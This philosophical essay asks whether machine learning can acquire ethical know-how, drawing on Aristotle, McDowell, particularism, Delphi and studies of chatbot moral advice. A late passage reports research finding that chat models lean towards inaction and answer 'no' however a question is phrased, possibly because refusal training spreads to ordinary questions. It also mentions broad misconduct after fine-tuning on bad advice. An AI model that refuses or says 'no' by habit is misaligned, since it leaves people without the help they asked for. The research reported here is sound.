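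### Why Aristotle separated wisdom from craft

Aristotle thought that people acquire virtues by practice, as they acquire crafts. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that we become just by doing just things and become builders by building. In Book VI, however, he distinguishes practical wisdom (*phronesis*), which is good judgement about how to act, from *techne*, which is skill in making things.

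Making aims at a product, such as a shoe or a ship, and one can judge it without knowing anything about the maker. Acting well has no separate product, because acting well is itself the aim. In Book II Aristotle adds that an act shows virtue only if the person knows what they are doing, chooses the act for its own sake and acts from a settled character. If the clinician tells the man the truth in exactly the right words because she fears a lawsuit, there may be nothing wrong with the conversation, but it doesn't show practical wisdom.

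He also argues that deliberate mistakes count differently in skill and in practical wisdom. A driving instructor who stalls the car on purpose, to show a pupil what it feels like, is a better driver than someone who can't help stalling. But a clinician who terrifies a patient on purpose shows a worse character than one who does it through clumsiness.

Each craft also has a limited goal, whereas practical wisdom concerns living well as a whole. A surgeon's skill, however great, covers how to remove a tumour but not whether a frail patient with a few months left should spend one of them recovering from the operation.

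Lowney nevertheless calls phronesis, or practical wisdom, a skill for living whose main product is the person who has it. He also agrees with Aristotle that virtue requires the right feelings, so a courageous person feels neither too much fear nor too little. If "skill" covers all this, calling practical wisdom a skill seems harmless. But a face-recognition program then gives no reason to think that a machine could have practical wisdom, because recognising a face does not require any particular character or feeling.

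The point about deliberate mistakes also applies to language models. Suppose one model can write only kind replies to the man with cancer, and another can write kind or cruel ones, depending on what the user asks for. An engineer would say the second model has the greater ability. Aristotle had a separate word for this kind of ability, usually translated as "cleverness", meaning the capacity to achieve whatever goal one has. He thought practical wisdom required both cleverness and a good goal.

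His distinction shows that learning which words a wise clinician would choose is not enough for practical wisdom, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't learn them. Someone who wants only a useful adviser might accept this and ask whether even the choice of words can be learned from examples.

### Annas on skill that includes understanding

The philosopher Julia Annas defends the comparison between virtue and skill in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), but she uses "skill" more narrowly than the Dreyfuses do. On her account, a practical skill involves a need to learn and a "drive to aspire". The learner has to understand what the teacher is doing and why, and try to do it better for themselves. She also holds that an expert can explain to a learner why one way of doing something is better than another.

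Annas contrasts skill with routine. Someone who drives the same road to work every day may eventually do it with hardly a thought, and their driving need not improve. A good pianist may also play without thinking about each finger, but the playing remains open to improvement and responds to what the pianist is trying to achieve. Both performances are fluent, so fluency alone doesn't show whether an ability is skill or routine.

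A junior doctor might notice that a senior colleague always pauses after saying the word "cancer". If he learns only to pause there, he'll also pause when the patient has already read the word in a letter and is waiting for the details. If he understands that the pause lets the patient take in a shock, he can leave it out when there's no shock and move it when the bad news is the prognosis. This is the problem of generalisation again, and Annas's answer is that a learner who understands the point of an action knows how to continue it in new cases.

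If Annas is right, ethical know-how resembles some skills, but not driving or recognising a face. People don't usually aspire to get better at recognising their friends, and nobody can explain to a learner how to do it. Driving is somewhere in between, since most drivers let it become routine and a few keep improving.

Annas's account may ask too much of good people. Many kind people are bad at explaining themselves, and few of us would think a nurse less kind because she could say only that a patient "needed somebody to sit with him". Annas can reply that this is an explanation, if a short one, and that a nurse who had no idea why she was sitting there would be strange. This reply seems right about the nurse, but it lowers the standard of explanation so far that a language model would often seem to meet it. Whether a model's explanation accurately describes what guided its answer is a separate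 question.

The drive to improve separates people from models more clearly, at least in standard training. If all the examples come from clinicians who talk too much, a model that also talks too much scores best. A junior doctor who learned from the same clinicians might notice that their patients were not following, and decide to say less.

### McDowell's argument that virtue is not codifiable

Annas's account explains why rules might be a poor way to teach. In *Virtue and Reason*, the philosopher John McDowell (1979) argues that they also fail to describe what a good person knows. He takes kindness as his example. A kind person can reliably tell when a situation calls for kindness, and acts for that reason alone. If they needed a further incentive, such as a good reputation, the act wouldn't show kindness. McDowell therefore describes virtue as a sensitivity to what situations require,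 a sort of perceptual capacity. The kind person need not have the concept of kindness and may think of the act only as "the thing to do".

McDowell adds that nobody can fully have one virtue without the others. Kindness requires attention to people's feelings, but sometimes a person's right matters more, even though respecting it will upset somebody. A clinician who only tended to spare people's feelings would do what the daughter asks. A kind clinician, in McDowell's sense, would also notice that the man may have a right to know what is wrong with him, and could tell which consideration matters more here.

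We might suppose that this clinician has a general principle, perhaps without being able to state it, and deduces her conclusion from it:

- Patients who want to know their diagnosis should hear it.
- This patient wants to know his.
- So he should hear it.

McDowell finds it quite implausible that any reasonably adult moral outlook fits into principles that could play this role. However carefully people write the rules, applying them mechanically will sometimes seem wrong to them, and not necessarily because they have changed their minds. For example, the man may want to know his diagnosis but arrive at the appointment straight from his brother's funeral. If the clinician adds "unless the patient is very upset", the rule excuses her from telling almost anyone, since most people who expect bad news are very upset. Autor's list of the features of a chair has the same problem.

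McDowell gives little direct argument for this claim. He expects it to be obvious to anyone without the prejudice that a person can judge consistently only if some formula guides them, and most of the paper attacks that prejudice. He uses Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who adds two correctly up to 1,000 and then begins adding four. McDowell argues that even where we have a formula, people go on in the same way because they share a sense of what is similar to what. Our confidence that they will go on correctly doesn't come from detecting a hidden mechanism that keeps them to the formula. If arithmetic depends on such a shared sense, the fact that ethics openly depends on it too is no reason to think ethical judgements are inconsistent.

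This is a good answer to someone who thinks that a moral code *must* exist, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. Arithmetic also depends on the shared sense of similarity, and it has a code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports a similar doubt about comparing moral judgement with perception, since a fluent speaker can just "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical even if rules govern grammar. The case against a moral code therefore rests mainly on our long experience of moral rules needing exceptions.

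In McDowell's account of learning, a pupil sees what to do in a few instances, hears some talk about why, and then copes with new ones. This is remarkable, but it doesn't help to suppose that the pupil has worked out a universal formula from so little, because that would be at least as hard to explain. McDowell suggests instead that such teaching can change which similarities the pupil is sensitive to, given a common human nature and shared forms of life. In machine learning terms, he attributes the pupil's success to an inductive bias, which he thinks comes from being human and growing up among other people.

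If virtue is uncodifiable, in the sense that no code of any sort can capture it, then every trained model will get some ethical cases wrong. A finished model is a formula that an engineer could print out, so a model that gave the right verdict in every possible case would itself codify ethics. McDowell doesn't say how many cases a model would get wrong, and people get cases wrong as well.

Taken that strictly, however, the claim is a problem for people too, because a good person's brain is a physical system, and a complete description of its workings would presumably yield a formula for that person's verdicts. McDowell allows that knowledge of a physiological mechanism could support predictions about what someone will do. His claim is easier to defend if it covers only rules that people could state and then follow without further judgement. This narrower claim still counts against writing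 moral rules by hand, but learning from examples doesn't require anyone to write such rules.

### Whether moral verdicts must share a pattern

Moral *particularism* is the view that morality does not depend on principles. Its best-known argument is that a fact can favour an action in one case and count against it in another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason either way, depending on the context.

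Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), pointing out how closely moral judgements follow descriptions of the facts. If we hear that someone broke a promise, we think it wrong. If we then hear that breaking it saved a life, we think it right, and if we hear that many more people died as a result, we think it wrong again.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith's main argument concerns how people learn moral words. People learn "right" from a limited number of examples, then apply it to new cases, mostly in agreement with one another. The best explanation, the three argue, is that the examples have something in common and that learners pick it up. The common factor may be very complicated, and might be a list of alternatives, so that every right action has feature F₁, or F₂, or F₃, and so on. But they think our agreement about new cases would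 be incredible if right actions had nothing in common that one could describe in non-moral terms.

If this argument succeeds, it supports Autor's reply, because machine learning is good at finding patterns that nobody can state. But the argument must show more than that moral verdicts depend on the facts. It must also show that the verdicts are regular enough for a learner to predict unseen ones from those already seen. Nearly all philosophers accept that two cases can't differ morally without differing in some other way. It follows that one could in principle draw up a table with a verdict for every possible description, but both sides agree that such a table would not be a moral principle. It would not help a learner either. Suppose the librarian in the earlier example had decided about fines by tossing a coin for each of the 16 possible cases. Her decisions could still be listed in a complete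 table, but someone who had seen 12 of them could not predict the other four.

Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, collects several replies on behalf of particularism. In one, Jay Garfield argues that people, having limited minds, can learn a pattern only if it is short and clear, and that nobody has produced such a pattern even for the word "game". Trained networks weaken this reply considerably, because they too learn from a limited number of examples, and they pick up regularities in photographs that nobody has put into a short formula.

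Other replies explain how people could use a word without finding anything common to all its cases. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin, which suggests that they compare new cases with typical ones. John Horty suggests that people rely on default assumptions, such as that birds fly, and withdraw them when they learn that the bird is a penguin. Both accounts are reasonable, but a machine could follow either without much difficulty. A program can measure how closely a case resembles a typical one, and programmers have been writing defaults with exceptions for decades. A particularist could therefore use these accounts to rebut Jackson, Pettit and Smith, but not to object to machine learning.

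Tsu builds a further reply from McDowell's earlier work on rule-following, and this one does raise an objection. McDowell thinks the actions a moral word applies to may have nothing in common that anyone could pick out without at least understanding the outlook of the people who use the word. Tsu illustrates this with a Chinese example of filial piety, in which an elderly man puts on colourful clothes and dances for his even older parents. A foreigner could learn to recognise such dances after watching several, but not know why they count as piety. Presumably the foreigner would also fail to recognise piety in an act that looked nothing like dancing.

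These views are closer than they seem. Jackson, Pettit and Smith infer a pattern from people's success with new cases, but that success entitles them to infer only a pattern that people can learn. McDowell can accept that people extend a moral word with some regularity, and add that only someone with human interests would find that regularity natural to follow. As Tsu notes, McDowell claims only that there need not be a pattern that can be described in non-moral terms, so McDowell hasn't shown that a machine must fail to find one.

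Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge offer a further argument for principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think that someone with practical wisdom can judge reliably across a full range of new circumstances only if a limited number of considerations matter and affect one another in regular ways. Critics reply that this exaggerates what wise people can do, since even their skill may fail in utterly novel circumstances. The critics' reply seems realistic, and it makes the standard for a machine easier to meet, because failing in such circumstances would not by itself make a model worse than a wise person.

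There is little reason, then, to think that moral verdicts have too little pattern for a machine to learn from. A language model also has an advantage over the foreigner in Tsu's example, who sees only the dance. The model was trained on stories about dutiful children, and the people who told them often explained what was admirable in them. Because the descriptions it learns from already contain words such as "cruel", "tactful" and "dutiful", McDowell's doubt about patterns in *non-moral* descriptions applies to it only in part.

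### Predicting kindness and being kind

A confidence trickster may know exactly what a kind person would say to a grieving widow, and say it. He has learned enough of the pattern of kindness for his purposes, but he doesn't care about the widow. So someone can predict the judgments of good people without sharing the concern behind them, at least in familiar situations. McDowell would say that the trickster lacks virtue. It is less clear whether he would also deny that the trickster could keep predicting correctly.

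McDowell explains the role of concern with the example of someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. Several facts could have moved this person, including how good the party would be, but a good person sees the friend's trouble as the one that matters. McDowell doesn't think we can divide this way of seeing the situation into a neutral observation, which anyone might make, and a separate wish to help. He argues that we must see situations more or less as good people do to understand which facts stand out for them. In a footnote, he allows that someone might appreciate a way of thinking without sharing it, if their own is similar enough. The trickster may qualify, since he has friends and griefs. A machine has nothing obviously similar, but it has learned from the writing of many people who have both.

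McDowell also thinks that, for a virtuous person, the decisive consideration often *silences* the others instead of outweighing them. Suppose the man's need to know scores 10. Under a balancing rule, the clinician tells him only if that score exceeds the score for her own embarrassment. Under a silencing rule, she ignores her embarrassment and tells him. If embarrassment never scores above 6 in the training examples, the two rules give identical verdicts, and the examples can't show which one the clinicians were following. But if, in a later case, the clinician's own mistake delayed the diagnosis and her embarrassment scores 12, she would still tell the man under the silencing rule but not under the balancing rule.

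A model could learn the silencing rule if its examples included enough clinicians who had admitted their mistakes, so caring about the man is not the only way to get the right answer. But caring also gives the clinician a reason to ignore her embarrassment in a case unlike any she has met. A machine without that concern would have to learn the same priority from its examples or its pretraining, and only tests on unusual cases could show whether it had done so.

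Accurate prediction would be valuable in itself. A junior doctor could ask a program what an experienced and humane clinician would say to the man. The program's lack of concern need not make the advice worse, and the doctor would supply the concern. But a hospital that wanted to avoid complaints could use the same predictions to write kind-sounding letters that hide its errors. If a system acts on its own, its behaviour depends on the goals it learned in training as well as on what it can predict.

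### The four conditions in the clinic

Four conditions have favoured learning from examples: many relevant examples, checkable outcomes, agreement among experts and stable standards. The diagnosis case falls short on all four, though more on some than on others.

Clinicians give patients bad news every day, but few hospitals record the conversations, and clinicians may write in their notes only that they "discussed" the diagnosis. Relevant examples would be rarer still. Suppose a hospital recorded 2,000 such conversations, that a relative had asked for silence in 2 per cent of them, and that one in ten of those patients had also said something ambiguous about wanting to know. Only four cases would resemble the one at the start of this section. This shortage is serious, but money and patients' consent could reduce it, and novels, memoirs and case discussions contain many more examples.

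The lack of a checkable outcome is a much more serious problem. A pathologist can confirm the cancer by examining more tissue, but no test can confirm that the clinician was right to tell the man. She can find out whether he understood her, whether he came back for treatment and how distressed he was a month later. These facts do not show whether she was right, because bad news distresses people even when a clinician delivers it well, and a man who never learned the truth might have spent a cheerful month making plans he could not keep. Nobody can observe how the same man would have fared if she had decided differently. Researchers could compare large groups of patients, but they would first have to decide whether peace of mind matters more than the chance to put one's affairs in order, which is part of what the clinician was trying to judge.

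Experts agree about much of the case. Hardly any clinician would leave this diagnosis on an answering machine, and most would try to find out what the man meant by leaving it to the doctors. They disagree more about the daughter's request, especially across countries, since in some the family expects to hear first and in others the patient does. A majority vote would hide this disagreement, as it does with tumours, but a later test may settle a disagreement about a tumour. Experts therefore disagree mainly in the hard cases, where someone would most want a model's help.

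Standards for telling patients they have cancer have changed drastically within living memory. In *What to Tell Cancer Patients* (1961), Donald Oken reported that about 90 per cent of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to disclose the diagnosis. Dennis Novack and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to doctors at another American hospital and reported in 1979 that 97 per cent preferred to disclose it. Engineers who retrain a model every few months could keep up with a standard that takes eighteen years to reverse. But a model trained on the judgements of doctors in 1961 would have advised the clinician to do as the daughter asked, and a large majority of experts would have agreed.

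## What systems trained on moral judgements have learned

Philosophers were debating what a neural network could know about morality long before engineers trained one on over a million moral judgements. In the 1990s the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that people's moral knowledge works much as a trained network does. Churchland (1998) extended a general theory of neural networks to mathematical, musical and moral knowledge, which he expected to be hard tests of the theory.

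### Prototypes and moral talk

The activity levels of three units in a network can be written as three numbers, which define a point in three-dimensional space. Training adjusts the network until cases of the same kind produce points close together. Suppose typical acts of kindness produce points around (0.9, 0.1, 0.8) and typical acts of cruelty produce points around (0.1, 0.9, 0.2). Churchland called such central points *prototypes*. A new case at (0.8, 0.2, 0.7) lies about 0.17 from the kindness prototype and about 1.11 from the cruelty prototype, so the network classifies it as kind. A brain has far more dimensions to work with, but Churchland thought the principle was the same.

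On this view, a child learns what cruelty is by acquiring a region of such a space, and needs no definition. Churchland complains in *Rules* that most theories of moral knowledge have looked for rules that guide behaviour, although many other social animals live in well-ordered groups without a language to state rules in. His view could also explain some moral disagreements. Two clinicians may both know what deceit and mercy are, but the daughter's telephone call activates the prototype of deceit in one and of mercy in the other. They argue by pointing to different features of the case until one of them sees it differently.

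The British philosopher Andy Clark agreed with Churchland that no list of rules could hold everything a morally experienced person knows. But in 1996 he replied that Churchland had neglected what people do with moral language. If a clinician tells a colleague that the man "has a right to know", the remark hardly sums up her expertise and would make a crude rule, but it draws her colleague's attention to a consideration that the two of them can dispute. They may then reach a decision that neither would have reached alone. Clark thought this sort of collaboration was central to moral life, so he regarded general moral statements as tools for solving problems together.

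Churchland could answer that such remarks work by activating prototypes in the listener, and Clark later tried to reconcile rules with know-how. But Clark's point still matters in practice for machine learning, because a network that learns only from verdicts may acquire something like prototypes but gets no examples of people persuading one another. Language models learn from both verdicts and a great deal of such persuasion.

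### Small networks on killing and letting die

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, suggested that neural networks could help explain how people classify moral cases without principles. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, built networks to examine this suggestion.

Guarini's cases were short descriptions in which one person kills another or lets them die, with a motive or a consequence, such as defending oneself or making money. The network processed each description one part at a time, retaining some information about the earlier parts, and then classified the act as acceptable or unacceptable. After training on a few dozen labelled cases, it could also classify new ones. Nobody had given it a principle, so in a modest way it did what Dancy had suggested.

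The new cases combined the same few people, acts and motives, so nothing in them was very unfamiliar to the network. It could have done well by learning that self-defence counts in favour of an act and greed counts against it. Philosophers call such principles *contributory* because each describes what one feature contributes to a verdict, which other features may still overturn. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Guarini uses the networks to question Dancy's suggestion, and argues that contributory standards short enough for a person to survey can describe how cases resemble one another. When he later analysed the internal states of such a network, he again found contributory standards useful for describing how it had grouped the cases. A system may therefore behave in ways that principles describe well even if it has no stated principles.

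Guarini also argued in 2006 that a network might classify cases without consulting principles, but that principles best explain how people *reclassify* a case on reflection. A pair of cases that the philosopher James Rachels published in 1975 illustrates this. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to gain an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but the child slips and hits his head, and Jones stands by and lets him drown. Someone who thought letting die was much less serious than killing may find Jones just as bad as Smith, and then wonder whether they were right to excuse people in other cases for only letting someone die.

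To do this, the person has to notice what separates the two cases and ask whether it should matter elsewhere. Guarini's classifier could not do either. An engineer could change the labels and retrain it, but then the engineer would have done the reflecting. This seems right about a network that can only sort cases, but it does not show that every learned system has the same limitation. A system that handles language can at least compare two cases and state the difference.

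### How Delphi learned from 1.7 million judgements

In October 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington put Delphi, a much larger moral classifier, online. Visitors could type in almost any action and receive a verdict. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports in its revised preprint that the public had sent Delphi over four million queries. A journal version followed in 2025.

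Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, describe the training set, which they named the Commonsense Norm Bank. It combines four earlier collections:

| Collection | Contents | Approximate number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Judgements of everyday situations | 1,500,000 |
| Moral Stories | Short narratives with a moral and an immoral action | 144,000 |
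| Social Bias Frames | Online posts that may express prejudice | 28,000 |
| ETHICS | Moral situations chosen for being clear-cut | 21,000 |

The total of 1.7 million exceeds the number of separate human judgements because the researchers turned statements into questions, combined actions with different amounts of background, and reversed many statements. For example, "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" also produced "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", paired with an answer rejecting it. The people who made the judgements were mostly educated white crowdworkers in the United States.

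Delphi began as T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. Some of Delphi's makers had already trained T5 further on questions that need common sense, which moral judgements often need too. Judging a dare to touch a live wire, for instance, requires knowing that live wires are dangerous. Jiang and colleagues then trained the resulting model on the Norm Bank for about 72 hours, in four passes through the whole collection. It learned to produce a classification (good, bad or a matter of personal discretion) and a short phrase such as "it's rude".

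Delphi handled many small changes of context well. It labelled mowing the lawn late at night rude when the neighbours were in town, but not when the person lived in the middle of nowhere. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. The researchers also wrote 259 situations in which added details complicated a simple act. Whenever the details made people's judgements more or less favourable, Delphi's judgements moved in the same direction, although they matched the size of the change only 74.5 per cent of the time.

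Crowdworkers judged, by majority vote, that 92.8 per cent of Delphi's answers to 1,000 examples held back from training were plausible. Given no examples in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent, GPT-3.5 79.4 per cent and GPT-4 79.5 per cent. Jiang and colleagues concluded that general-purpose models have only a limited moral sense and need explicit moral teaching.

Their own figures suggest a less dramatic explanation. GPT-3 rose from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent when the researchers put up to 30 worked examples in its prompt, which closed over two-thirds of the gap with Delphi. Thirty examples can hardly teach a model right from wrong, but they can show it what sort of answer is wanted. Delphi itself reached 86.9 per cent after training on only a thousandth of the Norm Bank, or about 1,700 examples, and 93.2 per cent after training on all of it. Part of the 86.9 per cent may reflect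 lucky guesses, since there were only two classes to choose between. Still, Delphi apparently owed much of its success to what T5 had already learned from human writing, as one would expect if pretraining gives a model a sense of which cases are alike.

Delphi's score is good evidence that everyday moral verdicts have a pattern a machine can learn, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument would lead us to expect. But crowdworkers supplied both the training examples and the judgements used to score Delphi, so the score measures agreement with people like them. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares Delphi with a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. That system would repeat common mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. The comparison is slightly unfair, because mathematicians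 can prove that belief false, and moral philosophers have nothing as decisive. But moral majorities can be wrong too, as most doctors in 1979 would have said of their predecessors in 1961.

### Changes of wording and amount

Visitors soon found that Delphi gave some absurd verdicts. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that it rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children "reasonable", and rated spending $15,000 or $15 million okay too. It classed the spending as wasteful only at $15 billion. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* found that Delphi rated becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, the researchers acknowledged that Delphi handled illegal acts poorly, and gave the example that being in a hurry should never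 excuse running a red light.

Jiang and colleagues tested for prejudice more systematically. They combined 38 statements of rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, which gave 8,094 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of them. The rate was highest, at about 6 per cent, for descriptions of social and economic status, such as "homeless people". When the researchers inserted "should", as in "poor people *should* have the right to own property", the overall rate fell to 0.2 per cent.

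The researchers took the difference to show that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as their prejudices. But the original sentences are ambiguous. Someone who denies that people from North Korea have a certain right may mean, correctly, that their government doesn't respect it. Some of the 105 rejections may therefore be accurate descriptions of an unjust world. The word "should" rules out that reading, so the 16 rejections that remained are harder to excuse.

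Delphi's judgements about customs in other cultures were also patchy. It correctly labelled kissing on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, but it labelled eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

Jiang and colleagues tried to fix Delphi in two ways. First, they selected about 78,000 queries from the public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and paid people to correct Delphi's answers. Training on these corrections as well cut the share of rights it rejected from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. Second, they added rules. A program broke each situation into parts, collected Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases of the whole, and applied ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It then looked for the largest set of consistent verdicts and took a majority vote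 among them. Delphi alone had classed "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral, but the combined system rejected it. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on difficult queries from the public and fell by 2 points on the Norm Bank.

The need for these repairs makes Delphi's success a weaker answer to the tacit knowledge objection. The researchers had chosen to train Delphi on examples partly because written principles are brittle. They then found that a few written principles, which almost anyone could have stated, corrected mistakes that Delphi still made after training on 1.7 million examples.

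### Describing morality and pronouncing on it

Soon after Delphi's release, Zeerak Talat and colleagues published a critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). Delphi's makers had presented the system as a model of *descriptive* ethics, which records what people think is right. Talat and colleagues argued that it was an inconsistent model of *normative* ethics, which concerns what is right. Delphi would output "it's wrong" rather than "most of these people would call this wrong", which would have described the crowdworkers' opinions. Training on many people's verdicts pushes a model towards the most common answer, and Talat and colleagues objected to presenting that answer as if it settled the moral question.

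They also objected to the assumption that machines will inevitably make moral judgements without human oversight. Delphi's makers had argued that AI systems were already making morally loaded decisions, such as when screening job applications, and that human supervision could not keep up. Even if that is true, one could respond by using fewer such systems.

In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues reply that researchers who stress how personal and varied morality is make the project look futile. They cite work in law, anthropology and psychology that finds important similarities between people's moral systems, and they hope that machines can learn whatever is widely shared. This answers the worry about disagreement fairly well, but it doesn't address the distinction between describing moral views and making moral judgements, because even a report of universal agreement only describes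 what people think.

The journal version deals with that distinction mostly by making smaller claims. The 2021 abstract referred to teaching machines "moral sense", while the 2025 abstract described Delphi as a system "trained to predict the moral judgements of US participants". Jiang and colleagues now say that they do not necessarily endorse the judgements in the Norm Bank, and that Delphi is not ready to act as an authority on anyone's daily decisions. These limits are sensible, but the researchers also treat Delphi's prejudices as faults to repair, even though Delphi may have learned them quite accurately from the crowdworkers. A purely descriptive model should reproduce its subjects' prejudices. To call the prejudices errors, the researchers needed a moral standard that did not come from the crowdworkers, and they took one from the Universal Declaration.

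### Readers who preferred GPT-4o to an ethicist

Unlike Delphi, which could give only a phrase, general-purpose chatbots can write a page of advice, and researchers have compared this advice with an expert's. In the first of two studies in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), people rated a GPT model's explanations of its moral judgements slightly above those that other people had written.

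The second study compared advice from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' letters in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They judged GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

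The result shows that readers approve of the advice, which the title accurately reflects with the word "perceived". The raters were recruited online and had no dilemma of their own at stake, and the study did not follow anyone who acted on the advice. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should be skeptical of such investigations because the questions put to the column are so difficult.

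Training gives another reason for caution. Developers fine-tune chatbots partly on raters' preferences, so a chatbot that pleases new raters has done well at something close to its training task. If people tend to prefer advice that is warm, orderly and a little longer, training will produce such advice whether or not its content is wise. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this argument about an earlier study, in which people compared ten pairs of answers from GPT-4 and from university students. Appiah is a far more practised writer than most students, so style is less likely to explain all of the later result. But he writes for magazine readers who enjoy an argument, and raters looking for reassurance may not enjoy one.

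The result still matters. A clinician who wanted help with wording would have good reason to consult a tool whose advice 900 people found thoughtful, though she would have less reason to let it decide whether to tell the man.

### Inaction and the word "no"

Another kind of study changes a question and tests whether the answer changes. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, all since replaced by newer models. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes the first two experiments. In the first, the researchers gave 22 dilemmas to the models and to 285 people chosen to represent the US population. Some set self-interest against the common good, and others set good consequences against a moral rule.

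The models chose the common good more often than people did. A model gives up no money or time by being altruistic in this way, but neither does a person answering a questionnaire. In the other dilemmas, the models more often endorsed doing nothing. People also have this preference, which psychologists call *omission bias*, but it was stronger in the models.

The second experiment, with 490 people, confirmed this and also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. Suppose one user asks a model whether the clinician should tell the man his diagnosis, and another asks whether she should keep it from him. If the model answers "no" to both, it gives them opposite advice because they phrased the question differently. People did not show this bias. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both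 biases persisted in the models when the researchers used more realistic cases.

The bias towards inaction may reflect a respectable moral view, taken further than most people take it. Many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and some philosophers defend the belief. It would be hard to prove the bias wrong from these dilemmas. The preference for "no" is much better evidence that something other than the merits of the case guided the answers, because no moral view makes the right course of action depend on whether the questioner used the word "tell" or "keep".

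Cheung and colleagues also compared models before and after fine-tuning, and concluded that the biases probably come from the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. If so, training on more human writing would not remove them. Developers have good reason to make a chatbot decline dangerous requests, and a habit of declining could plausibly spread to questions where "no" isn't the cautious answer. The broad misconduct that follows training on bad car advice may be an extreme case of the same effect, since there too fine-tuning changes answers to questions that its examples did not cover.

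An older comparison bears on Clark's disagreement with Churchland. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes work by Nunes and colleagues (2024), who asked GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 to rate general moral values and to judge particular cases. Within each questionnaire, the models were about as consistent as people. But the values a model endorsed accounted for only 1 to 10 per cent of the variation in its judgements of cases, compared with 17 to 38 per cent for people, which is not high either. The models had learned moral talk and moral verdicts, but the two were only weakly related.

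### Testing for competence

A model's answers can match crowd judgements and earn high ratings from readers, yet be produced for bad reasons. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish *moral performance*, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, the ability to produce them "based on morally relevant considerations". On these definitions, Delphi's 92.8 per cent and GPT-4o's ratings both measure performance.

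The distinction resembles the one between a program that recognises horses and one that recognises a watermark on photographs of horses. It matters most when a system handles a new case. UAB, the Alabama university where co-author Joshua May works, mentions decisions about who should receive an organ transplant. A hospital cannot test such a system on every possible patient, so it needs grounds for expecting good decisions about patients unlike those in the tests. The co-authors argue that competence would probably be the best grounds.

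Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues see three difficulties in testing a model's moral reasoning. A model may imitate the moral reasoning in its training text without doing any, which they call the *facsimile problem*. A good decision usually depends on many considerations, some of them not moral, whose importance changes with the context. And a model used worldwide will have users with different moral outlooks, so agreement with one population can't be the standard for all of them. They propose combining adversarial tests, which try to expose good answers given for bad reasons, with confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence that the right considerations produced the answer.

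To apply such a test to the case of the man with cancer, a tester could write four versions of it. In two, the man has told the clinician plainly that he doesn't want to hear bad news, and in the other two he has asked her to tell him everything. Within each pair, the daughter's message is well written in one version and full of spelling mistakes in the other. A competent model should change its advice when the man's wishes change, but not when only the spelling changes. In an ordinary collection of cases, educated families might happen to be the ones whose relatives had asked for the truth. A model could then score well by responding to the spelling, and its score alone would not reveal this.

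This seems a clear improvement on counting agreements, and testers can do it without settling what a machine understands. But they must decide in advance which features are relevant. The man's wishes obviously are and the spelling obviously isn't, but clinicians disagree about the daughter's own wishes. Some would say her wishes matter only as evidence of what her father wants, and others that a family has its own claim to decide how it receives such news. A model that gave weight to her request would pass a test written by the second group and fail one written by the first.

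## Giving reasons for a judgement

Suppose the clinician tells the man that he has cancer, and his daughter calls to ask why. The clinician can answer that when she asked him how much he wanted to know, he said "everything". The daughter may reply that her father agrees with anyone in a white coat, and they can then argue about how much his answer meant. If the clinician could say only that telling him had felt right, the daughter would have nothing to argue with.

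### Whether good judgement includes giving reasons

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. On his view, to wonder whether an act is wrong is to wonder whether we could justify it to the people it affects. This suggests that someone who never knew why they acted as they did would lack part of ethical know-how. Annas also thinks experts can explain themselves, at least to learners. But Scanlon's theory requires only that a justification exists, and a decent person might be unable to give it when asked.

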